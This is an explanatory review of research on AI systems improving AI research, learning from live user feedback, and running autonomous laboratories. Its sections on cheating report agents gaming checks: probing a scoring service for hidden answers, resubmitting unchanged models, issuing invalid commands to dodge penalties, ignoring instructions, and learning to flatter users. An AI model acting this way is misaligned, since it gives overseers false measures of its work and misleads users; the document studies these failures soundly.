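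Jaffe and Sherburn then withheld the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to work out how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, chance could explain either drop. The experts had been able to see their scores, and might also have done worse without them. Still, the result fits the other studies. In Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), a November benchmark of 25 machine learning problems, agents have to devise their own measures of success, and all five models fell below the target. The newest models also fall short on less structured work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

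Novelty might also separate the successes from the failures, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. None of them contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the human experts invented nothing either. Most of their submissions combined known methods, and 8% changed one. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for an invention, or the tasks may not need one.

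Since December 2025, the best multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Newer models reach the expert's result much sooner, but the quality of the final result relative to the expert's has doubled only about every 15 months over the whole period. In the dispute over scarce chips, the faster trend supports people who expect an explosion, but only if it also holds in the far larger experiments that AI companies run.

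### Does an improved system make better improvements?

In most of these tests, the agents improved another model and stayed the same themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner went a step further and had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten failures and comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on. The experiment also stopped after one generation, so it didn't test whether the improved model would have been better at improving the next.

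Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI tried to repeat such a step many times in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score, for instance by training a better model. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own program and runs the new version on a fixed set of research tasks. The system keeps the new version only if it gets a better grade than every earlier one. The grade comes from private data that the research agent never sees, and every version gets the same budget.

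Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. Srikanth and colleagues compared the agents with one that people at Weco had developed over two years. They also measured reward hacking on a separate task, writing faster code for AI chips:

| Research agent | Grade on private data | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 0.703 | 55% |
| Final version | 0.778 | 32% |
| Weco's human-designed agent | 0.749 | 39% |

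The final version also matched or beat the human-designed agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather forecasting problem unlike anything in the run. Reward hacking fell even though the grade didn't measure it. But there were only 38 test cases, so the difference from the human-designed agent is about three cases.

The underlying language models stayed the same throughout, and some of the changes to the system around them are easy to understand. The starting version always worked on its best solution so far, and often got stuck. The final version divided its effort among five broad strategies, and every few steps it tried a different strategy on the best solution. It also kept a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which left more of the budget for new ones.

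In the eight-day run, Weco's human-designed agent did all the rewriting. The new versions were better researchers, but they were never used to write further versions, so the run couldn't show whether improvements compound. Srikanth and colleagues tested that separately, in what they call an ignition test. They ran the outer loop with an improved agent from the middle of the run and compared it with the human-designed agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were almost identical, 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

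A clear answer would be expensive. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference half as large as the typical variation between runs takes about 64 runs on each side. At the pace of the original run, each 50-step run would take about four days, so all 128 would take more than 500 days of running time. A company could finish sooner by doing the runs in parallel, but it would still have to pay for all of them.

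### A month with two official scores a day

The Virtual Cell Challenge 2026 allowed only two official scores a day, whereas AIDE² could grade every new version immediately. Entrants had to predict how unfamiliar human cells would respond when researchers reduced the activity of each of 300 genes. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents worked on the problem for 34 days with people guiding them.

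The official score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342. A score of 0 means doing no better than predicting the average response, and 1 means doing as well as a repeat of the real measurements. The entry came 123rd out of 1,458 teams on the main leaderboard and 102nd out of 807 when the organisers tested it on new cells. The campaign cost about $7,703.

Because official scores were scarce, the agents built a local grader from public data as a substitute. They ran 4,550 experiments against it and submitted only 47 entries to the official grader. The first version's scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the official scores. Whenever the two differed, the agents looked for the reason and revised the local grader, and later versions reached a correlation of about 0.8.

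One of the most useful revisions began when the researcher noticed that one of the six parts of the official score had been zero for every entry. That part gave no credit until the error fell below a threshold, so the agents couldn't tell whether they were getting closer. Once the substitute measured the error directly, the search produced the largest gain of the month. In general, people helped more by interpreting official results than by proposing methods. A few short messages a day were enough, but the researcher had to keep reminding the agents where to focus their effort.

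Wang and colleagues find that most large gains followed an improvement to the research process, such as better local scoring, rather than a new model of the cell. This is the best evidence here that improving the research process helps over a long project. But people made many of those improvements, and no parallel campaign ran without them for comparison. Progress also slowed, with the score rising by 0.075 in the first nine days and by 0.056 in the next 22. The later errors may have been harder to remove. If so, the better process could have prevented a sharper slowdown, but one campaign isn't enough to establish that.

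### How agents cheat, and what checking costs

Wen and colleagues met several kinds of reward hacking in the weak-to-strong study, none of which they had predicted:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- In programming, where the student had to judge whether code was correct, agents ran the code and read off the answer.
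- Some agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring service. They changed one prediction, submitted everything again, and saw whether the score went up.

Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents still cheated but used their submissions more carefully.

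Hidden tests give better protection, but they become less reliable with repeated use, because each time researchers use one to choose between methods, they favour methods that were lucky on that test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore used their hidden benchmark to pick the method and a separate audit, in which another AI system holds long conversations with the model, to test the final choice. Their monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 trials, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, much as in InnovationEval. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The true rate could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide their cheating.

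Careful design helps. An audit of *TasteVal* found no reward hacking in the official submissions of four recent models. But people always have to do some checking, and the effort it takes varies. Owen and Bye say that having to check everything an agent reports makes it less useful. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. The difference is plausible, because a person can test a short program on new data in a few hours but has to read an agent's records to find out whether it hid failed runs.

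The quality of the check also limits how far a system can improve itself. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank checks from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's opinion of its own work. Researchers have achieved more convincing self-improvement with stronger checks. By this ranking, AlphaProof had an almost ideal check, while an agent that judges for itself whether its theory of intelligence is promising has a very poor one.

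The worst case is an error that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, considers a research programme in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. It argues that even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, the results could look convincing and still contain systematic mistakes that both people and AI systems miss. The developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. This is an argument rather than a finding, but the successes with public benchmarks can't rule out the danger, because those studies used failures that people already know how to measure.

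### Judging ideas before testing them

Where experiments are slow or expensive, a researcher has to reject most ideas without trying them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety. They had Claude write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons between proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

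The result was 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to the 50% they would get by guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Before discussion and filtering, agreement between researchers was only 53%. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we don't know which would have worked, and a model with unusual but better judgement than the researchers would do badly on this test.

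*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with papers published in 2026. The models often proposed the problems and general methods that researchers took up, but rarely their concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, so most of these were probably weaker ideas rather than brilliant ones that everybody had missed.

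A model's ratings of how innovative ideas are can also be misleading. In *MLRC-Bench*, an earlier test based on seven machine learning research competitions, such ratings didn't match how well the agents' methods performed. The best agent, which used a Gemini model from late 2024, closed only 9.3% of the gap between a basic solution and the top human entries.

Models do better when they have some results to work from. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments from the same project. The best models closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that the score wouldn't change and the best prediction that random variation allows. An agent that can predict a result well enough doesn't need to run the experiment. Agents may therefore be able to do research with fewer experiments within an established project before they are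 good at deciding which project to start.

### What would show that the loop had closed

The clearest evidence would come from a sequence of AI systems that build their own successors. A company could give its current system a fixed supply of chips, the same data that its staff use, and six months to train a better one. It would then give the old and new systems the same starting materials and budget, and compare the successors they produce. If the new system's successor were reliably better, AI would have improved its own ability to do AI research. If this held for two or three more generations, a one-time gain would no longer be a good explanation.

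The result would mean little if people chose the research directions, repaired the software or reinterpreted the scores along the way, as they did in the virtual cell campaign. Independent evaluators would also need to measure the successors on tests the systems had never seen, including work without a ready-made score. There would have to be enough repeated runs to rule out luck, and the ignition test had too few. The improvements would also have to work in models as large as those the company sells, where the weak-to-strong method has so far shown no clear benefit.

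Such a result would show that the loop had closed, but not that progress was accelerating. To show acceleration, each generation would also have to make an equally large improvement in less time, without using more chips.

Nobody has run a test like this, but OpenRSI, an open research community, is preparing larger tests in which agents try to improve on human recipes for training models. Each run will have up to about 20,000 GPU-hours, almost seven times what each agent had in InnovationEval, which should show whether agents can manage training at a more realistic size. The scoring rules will still be fixed, though, so an agent could do very well without having to decide what was worth improving.

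## Learning from live users and real events

In most of those tests, people had prepared the scoring before the agents started. The world also produces feedback that nobody has to prepare, such as whether a predicted event happens, whether a programmer keeps an edit, and whether a viewer watches a video or swipes past it. Several groups have used such feedback to train AI systems or guide their experiments.

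### Forecasts scored by events

EvoForesight, a system from Renmin University of China and IQuest Research, learns by predicting the news. As Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, it reads 125 websites each day and writes questions about events due within 24 hours, such as the winning total in a weightlifting final. Search agents gather evidence, and a separate predictor turns the evidence into probabilities. After the events, another agent looks up what happened. The system can then update three things:

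- **The predictor's weights.** Training reinforces predictions that turned out to be right.
- **A library of written skills.** These are lessons from earlier searches, such as which source to check for a certain kind of question.
- **The question writer's instructions.** The system asks more questions of the kinds it tends to get wrong.

The answer to each question appears on the web soon after the event, so a model that searched during training could look it up instead of predicting it. EvoForesight therefore saves its evidence while the question is open. The predictor can read the saved evidence but can't search for more, and training changes only the predictor's weights.

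Chen and colleagues measure forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, while a 50% forecast scores 0.5, so lower is better. They tested new weights and new skills in separate experiments, so the two Brier columns aren't comparable with each other:

| Round | Brier score, new weights | Brier score, new skills | Error in numerical forecasts, new skills |
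|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.651 | 0.135 | 2.80% |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.128 | 2.40% |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.123 | 2.32% |
| 3 | not tested | 0.122 | 2.28% |

Every round helped, but by less than the one before. Chen and colleagues write that the gains "compound rather than saturate", though they acknowledge the slowdown and attribute it to later skills covering rarer subjects, which seldom come up in the test. That explanation may be right, but it doesn't show that the gains compound. The procedures that turn experience into updates also stayed the same throughout, so the system became better at forecasting but not measurably better at improving itself.

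The predictor got 53% of the harder questions right, compared with 60% of the ordinary ones. Training on the harder questions helped a little, improving its Brier score by 1.6% more than ordinary training did. The complete system ranked first for three weeks in a row on FutureX, a public leaderboard for forecasts.

### Learning from events that are already over

Developers can avoid waiting for events to happen by training on past ones, as long as they hide the outcomes from the model while it forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this method to improve a model's Brier score by 27% and halve the gap between its stated probabilities and how often events really happened. The trained model forecast better than one with seven times as many weights.

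Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to search for evidence as well as forecast, using more than 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Filters blocked anything published after each question's cutoff date. The model's calibration improved by 30–40%, and it learned to search less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8. *AlphaBet* (2026) has a model forecast each event on several dates and scores every forecast against the outcome. Each event then gives the model more practice at updating its views, but five forecasts of one election still depend on a single result.

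Hiding future information from a forecasting model is difficult. A note added in October to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that eight of the background summaries (0.8%) contained market prices the model was supposed to predict. The leak was too small to explain the model's gains, but it shows why such data need checking.

Past events can't show what would have happened if the system had acted differently. This is a bigger problem for an assistant than for a forecaster, because a forecaster only has to watch, while an assistant has to find out how people respond to what it does.

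### A coding assistant that learns from its users

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion or ignores it. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains it on these choices. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

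0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor then releases the updated model and collects new reactions, because this method needs data from the current version. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes it less distracting but doesn't show that it writes better code.

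Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, does more of the work itself, and each five-hour training cycle uses billions of tokens from user sessions. In a live comparison, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is noisy, so the model needs large batches of it to improve.

Composer also found ways to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in live use, because people trying to get work done will complain.

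### Agents that run a product's experiments

Companies can also have a language model run experiments on another product without changing the model's weights. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, that propose changes to the recommendation system, write the code and test it on users. They use A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one.

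Over three weeks, the agents proposed 374 ideas and launched 100, of which 10 were good enough to release to everyone. Together, the eight released in the main video feed increased time spent in the app by 0.561%. The agents' ideas succeeded about half as often as an engineer's (2.7% compared with 5.1%), but each AgentX worker ran eight times as many experiments at once as an engineer and produced 3.7 times as much extra app time per week.

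About 65% of the rejected ideas failed because the setting they needed was unavailable, often because another experiment was using it. Users are also scarce, because detecting small gains takes many of them. Suppose half of an app's users open it on a given day, and a change raises that to 50.1%. By a standard rule of thumb, a company needs about four million users in each group to detect the difference reliably. A video app with hundreds of millions of users can run many such tests, but a hospital has too few patients.

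The reason a change worked can also be unclear. In one test, the agents favoured videos that people tended to share, save or replay, but watch time rose by an unreliable 0.021%. They then ignored weak signals of this kind, adjusted for how active each user was, and started from a score aimed at watch time. The gain rose to 0.071%, but the agents made all three changes together, so nobody can tell which helped.

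Tests on recorded data are easier to run but less trustworthy. *AgentX* reports that 104 of 180 new recommendation models beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model on public data. Kuaishou tried 22 models on live users, and only five did better there. A follow-up, *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), reports that 560 of 636 experiments beat their baselines on recorded data over about 25 days. The system improved on its own earlier results much less often. In the longest-running setting, only 7 of 77 attempts to refine an earlier result beat every comparable predecessor, and only 5 of 120 attempts to combine results did.

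Amazon's twelve-week trial of automated research on book recommendations also relied on old data. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe more than 220 experiments on two systems. An experiment took 9 to 19 hours on one and 6 to 52 minutes on the other. The slower system recommended six books and was scored on whether they included the customer's next purchase. Four engineer-weeks of manual work had brought its success rate to 3.79%. Automated research raised it to 6.90% on the best date and an average of 6.18% over 11 dates. These are large gains, but live trials were still under way, so the study doesn't show that customers bought more books.

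The agents tried one unsuccessful training setting at least six times, although their instructions said not to. On the faster system, they raised the score for grouping similar books by creating very small groups that were useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues found that the agents never questioned whether they were pursuing the right measure. People had to do that, as in the virtual cell campaign.

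### How waiting limits learning

Feedback that arrives after an hour allows up to 8,760 successive rounds of learning a year, while feedback that takes three months allows four. If each round removes 1% of a system's remaining errors, halving them takes 69 rounds, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5.

| Time per round | Rounds per year | Time to halve the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 3 days |
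| 5 hours, as for Composer | 1,752 | 2 weeks |
| 1 day, as for EvoForesight's questions | 365 | 10 weeks |
| 3 months | 4 | 17 years |

Assuming that every round removes 1% of the errors is generous for the fast rounds, since EvoForesight's gains shrank after two or three rounds. It may be too low for the slow ones, because a company with three months between results could test many versions at once. If each three-month round removed 16% of the errors, about half would be gone in a year. More users make each round more informative without making its results arrive sooner.

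A company can shorten the wait by measuring an early sign of the outcome it cares about. A video app might train its system on today's watch time instead of waiting to see whether people still value the app next year. Each round of learning then takes much less time, but the system may learn to hold people's attention in ways they later regret.

Changing a system that people depend on also requires careful checks, which take time. Kuaishou limits which settings the agents may change, tries changes on a small share of traffic first, and has people review the results. If Cursor added a day of checks to Composer's five-hour cycle, it would complete about 300 rounds a year instead of 1,752. The risk is greater for medical or financial advice, where a bad version could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

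### When users reward the wrong thing

Jackson and colleagues' argument that users expose cheating fails when users like the result. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat assistant trained to earn "Love" reactions. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderately trained version received 9.7% more Love reactions than the original, and a more heavily trained version received 28% more. The training seems mainly to have changed the assistant's personality, and the heavily trained version began ending conversations unnecessarily. The increase in Love reactions therefore doesn't show that the answers became more accurate or useful.

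A particular danger of learning from users is that a system may learn to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too agreeable, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This is a problem for Silver and Sutton's proposal to steer an agent by its user's satisfaction, since a user may be satisfied only because the agent told them what they wanted to hear.

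Real users' reactions can be a slightly better training signal than a model's predictions of them, which contain errors. Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two as rewards for training the company's recommendation model. Training on live feedback increased time in the app by 0.299%, and training on predicted reactions increased it by 0.269%. The gap is small, so simulated feedback may be good enough for some purposes.

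Live learning also draws on private information. In another Kuaishou trial, an agent inferred from a user's job as a driver and searches for vehicle prices that the user wanted to see car adverts. Advertising revenue rose by 4.7% in a large group of users. The same kind of inference could reveal an illness or debt. Keeping each customer's data separate would reduce this risk, but it would also limit the rapid pooling that Patel expects, in which copies of a model share what they learn.

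### Does live feedback teach general skills?

Deployment can improve a product quickly. Tab learned when to make suggestions, and Composer became slightly better at making edits that people keep. But none of these studies tested whether live training on one kind of work improved performance on another. Cursor still trains its coding models mainly in simulated environments and uses live feedback to correct what the simulations miss.

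Forecasting gives the best hint of broader improvement, because the questions cover politics, sport, economics and much else. Turtel and colleagues' model also did well on questions from Metaculus, a separate forecasting site. That shows a general improvement in judging probabilities, but the model was still answering forecasting questions, so we can't conclude that it would become better at running a business or treating patients.

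These results don't refute the idea that AI must learn through deployment, since nobody has yet given a system with good continual learning a wide range of real jobs. They suggest that feedback loops will be fastest where people react immediately, which excludes much of the work Reed has in mind. Feedback may also slow down as AI takes on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer's users to check its work every few hours or less often, though the users' reactions should be more informative because they will be judging a finished result.

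A test that keeps some kinds of work out of training could narrow the dispute between Reed and Davidson, and it would help here too. Researchers would need to compare the model with an otherwise identical one that had received no live feedback.

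## How fast AI can run physical experiments

Programmers and video viewers react to an AI system within minutes or hours. Learning about materials or medicines takes longer, because substances need time to react and a person or machine has to mix, heat and measure them. In an autonomous laboratory, an AI model chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

### One round, step by step

One of the best-documented cases comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the language model GPT-5's six-month search for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method combines DNA, which specifies the protein, with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and chemicals such as salts and sugars. The test protein glows green, so its brightness shows how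 much the mixture has made.

Each round had six steps:

1. GPT-5 planned a set of plastic plates, each with 384 tiny wells. A plate tested 78 mixtures, four times each, alongside samples with known results.
2. Software checked that the robots could carry out the plan.
3. Robots dispensed the liquids.
4. The plates usually sat at 30°C for 20 hours while the protein formed.
5. An instrument measured the green light, and a program converted the readings into amounts of protein.
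6. GPT-5 read the results, wrote down its explanations and planned the next plates.

Ginkgo's staff still did a good deal of the work. They wrote the robots' programs, prepared the chemicals, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, identical wells often gave results that differed by more than 40%, so staff tested the liquids by hand and changed those that dispensed badly. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested.

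The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27% more protein per litre. It may not work as well for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues used one of the top recipes to make twelve other proteins, they detected only nine of them.

### Where the speed came from

Most of the speed came from running many experiments at once. The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. Testing them one at a time, at 20 hours each, would have taken about 82 years.

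The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, although the reaction needed only 20 hours. Planning, preparation and queues for the machines probably took up most of the rest. If automation removed all the time outside the reaction, rounds could be about 24 times as fast, which is the limit Amdahl's law sets for this experiment.

It is harder to tell how much GPT-5's choices contributed. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when staff gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the record recipe. Staff had also just improved the DNA and the lysate, so nobody can separate the effects. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90% of the record recipe's cost, and the laboratory's standard procedure used less of both. By a rough calculation, that difference in quantities accounts for $110 to $140 of the $276 saving.

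GPT-5 did show some good judgement. Before it had access to the paper, it suggested several of the cheap ingredients that made the record recipe possible. A parallel run in which a simpler search program chose the mixtures would have shown how much that judgement improved the results.

### The A-Lab and its disputed discoveries

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lab made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and measured how the product scattered X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. If less than half of the product was the target, another program chose a new recipe.

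That program recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed. If a new recipe led to a mixture the laboratory had already seen, the laboratory didn't need to follow it further. This could rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target. But 35 of the 41 successes came from the first set of recipes, which were based on published work, so learning from failures accounted for only six.

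Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab's results included no new materials. Their main objection concerns the order of atoms in a crystal. A prediction might put iron and chromium atoms in separate, fixed positions. If the two metals are mixed at random over those positions in the real powder, it may be a compound that chemists already know. X-rays often can't distinguish the two cases because iron and chromium scatter them similarly. Leeman and colleagues think about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted materials. They also found the automatic X-ray analysis unreliable.

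According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better. In a later *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues), the group said "new" had meant new to its prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The group removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed 40 successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. That left 36 successes out of 57 targets.

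After the correction, the results still support the claim that the A-Lab can make most of the materials it is asked to make, but no longer the claim that it discovered dozens of new ones. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about such cases: whether the robots ran the intended experiment, whether the result changed the next choice, and whether the record supports the final claim. The A-Lab did well on the first two but had trouble with the third.

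Faster robots make this problem worse. The A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day in 2023. If a careful analysis took a chemist half a day, the lab would have needed about ten chemists to keep up. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still set its direction and check its conclusions. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely.

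### Robots that learn the bench

Most autonomous laboratories need people to write programs for each procedure. In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write its own programs for a robot arm and ordinary instruments. The arm turned the knob of a hot plate while a camera read the display. After each step, Claude recorded what it thought had happened and then checked a scale, camera or other instrument. It saved programs and lessons for later runs, but its weights didn't change.

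In one task, the robot split water between two dishes. Claude noticed that water kept entering the dish after it told the arm to stop, so it saved a rule to stop 0.8 grams early, and later changed this to 1.2 grams. On repeated tasks, Claude and the robot took 22–59% less time on the last run than on the first. Pouring water to a target weight took 21 minutes at first and under 9 minutes on the third run. When Claude started again without its saved programs, the task took 23 minutes, so the programs probably explain most of the gain.

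This is good evidence that an AI system can shorten physical work by learning from it, but most of the time saved came from less reasoning and programming rather than faster movement. The last task, making an electrically conductive gel, took four hours, two of them at a fixed temperature. Practice therefore can't make the process more than twice as fast unless somebody finds a gel that sets faster. A person also had to refill containers and change cables when Claude asked.

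Other systems from 2026 have similar strengths and limits. Google connected an AI agent to a liquid-handling robot and kept a digital copy of the workbench so that software could catch collisions and empty containers before the robot moved. In a protein experiment, the agent picked out a molecule that seemed better, but control tests showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. Zhang's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026) reports that the agent then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Scientists still review the designs and supervise the robot. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers added language models to Eve, an older robot scientist. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes how the system chose questions about yeast, recommended experiments and used the results to refine its knowledge.

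A robot can't always carry out a well-planned experiment. AutoLabs, from a US national laboratory, turns a conversation with a scientist into instructions for a robot. Research & Development World reports that the robot could fully carry out only two of the five test experiments. Similarly, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models that answered scientific questions well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

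### Results and promises from two companies

Lila Sciences, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs a much larger operation to design messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that tells cells which protein to make. In *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026), Lila says it has made and tested more than 950,000 mRNA sequences in living cells and used the results to train its model. The number grew about 17-fold in a year. One design was still producing as much protein on day 15 as a standard sequence did on day 2.

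Three Lila scientists then used the platform to develop a treatment that makes a patient's own immune cells attack B cells, another kind of immune cell. None of them had worked on this type of therapy before, but they went from the first designs to results in monkeys in under six months. The monkeys' B cells stayed near zero for a week and were at 45% of their original level after two weeks, compared with 146% for a competing design. These results are impressive, but it is difficult to credit them to the model alone, because Lila also had automated laboratories and a large private data set. Lila could compare its mRNA only with published sequences, since other companies keep some of their designs secret.

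Lila has announced much more than this. *The future of discovery* lists new catalysts, carbon-capture materials, and hundreds of antibodies and other molecules that bind to medical targets, but outsiders can check little from a list.

Periodic Labs announced a plan in 2025 to build AI scientists and laboratories for them to run. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) quotes its launch statement, whose aims include finding superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) that work at higher temperatures. The company argues that its laboratories will produce data found nowhere else, including records of failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. That is a good reason to build the laboratories, but it doesn't show how well they work.

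### Waits that thinking cannot remove

Some processes would stay slow even with perfect planning. Lila had to wait 15 days to learn how much protein its mRNA made on day 15. Many human cells grow more slowly than bacteria and divide about once a day in a dish, so turning one cell into a million takes about 20 days (2²⁰ is about a million).

Engineers can sometimes speed up ageing with heat. Many chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C of warming, so a battery kept 30°C hotter than usual may age about eight times as fast. A ten-year test would then take 15 months. But heat can also cause damage that doesn't happen in normal use, so engineers still need to age some batteries at the usual temperature to confirm the result.

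An advanced chip typically spends three months or more in the factory, because machines build it layer by layer, finishing each one before starting the next. A design mistake found afterwards can add a few more months. A new factory takes years to build. Better simulations can catch more mistakes before production starts, but they don't shorten production.

Medicine has the longest waits. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) puts the average time from identifying a drug's target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. Some of that time goes to paperwork and recruitment, which people could speed up. But a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years has to run for five years, unless researchers rely on an earlier sign such as cholesterol.

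### Amodei's forecast for biology

In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names five things that can limit how much additional intelligence helps: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He considers only the laws of physics absolute. He expects these limits to hold a very capable AI system back at first, but thinks it would find ways around most of them over time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments.

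Amodei concludes that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That period would begin once AI systems are more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work in millions of copies, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. Much of the argument rests on the history of discovery, in which a few broad advances, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, have driven a large share of progress. People could have made many of these advances earlier. Scientists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before they turned it into a tool.

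Clinical trials limit how much AI can speed up drug development. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, five in the laboratory and seven in trials and review. Making the laboratory work ten times as fast would cut the total to 7.5 years, which is only 1.6 times as fast. AI might also find ten times as many good drugs, but with seven years of trials and review, those discovered after the third year would still miss a ten-year deadline. For the forecast to come true, trials would therefore have to be much shorter, and AI would also have to discover more drugs.

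Amodei expects trials to become shorter partly because many are slow only because the drugs barely work. There is sound statistics behind this. The rule of thumb that companies can use for A/B tests also gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n = 16 / d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25. It takes much less time to recruit 50 people than 800. But a smaller trial is less likely to reveal rare side effects.

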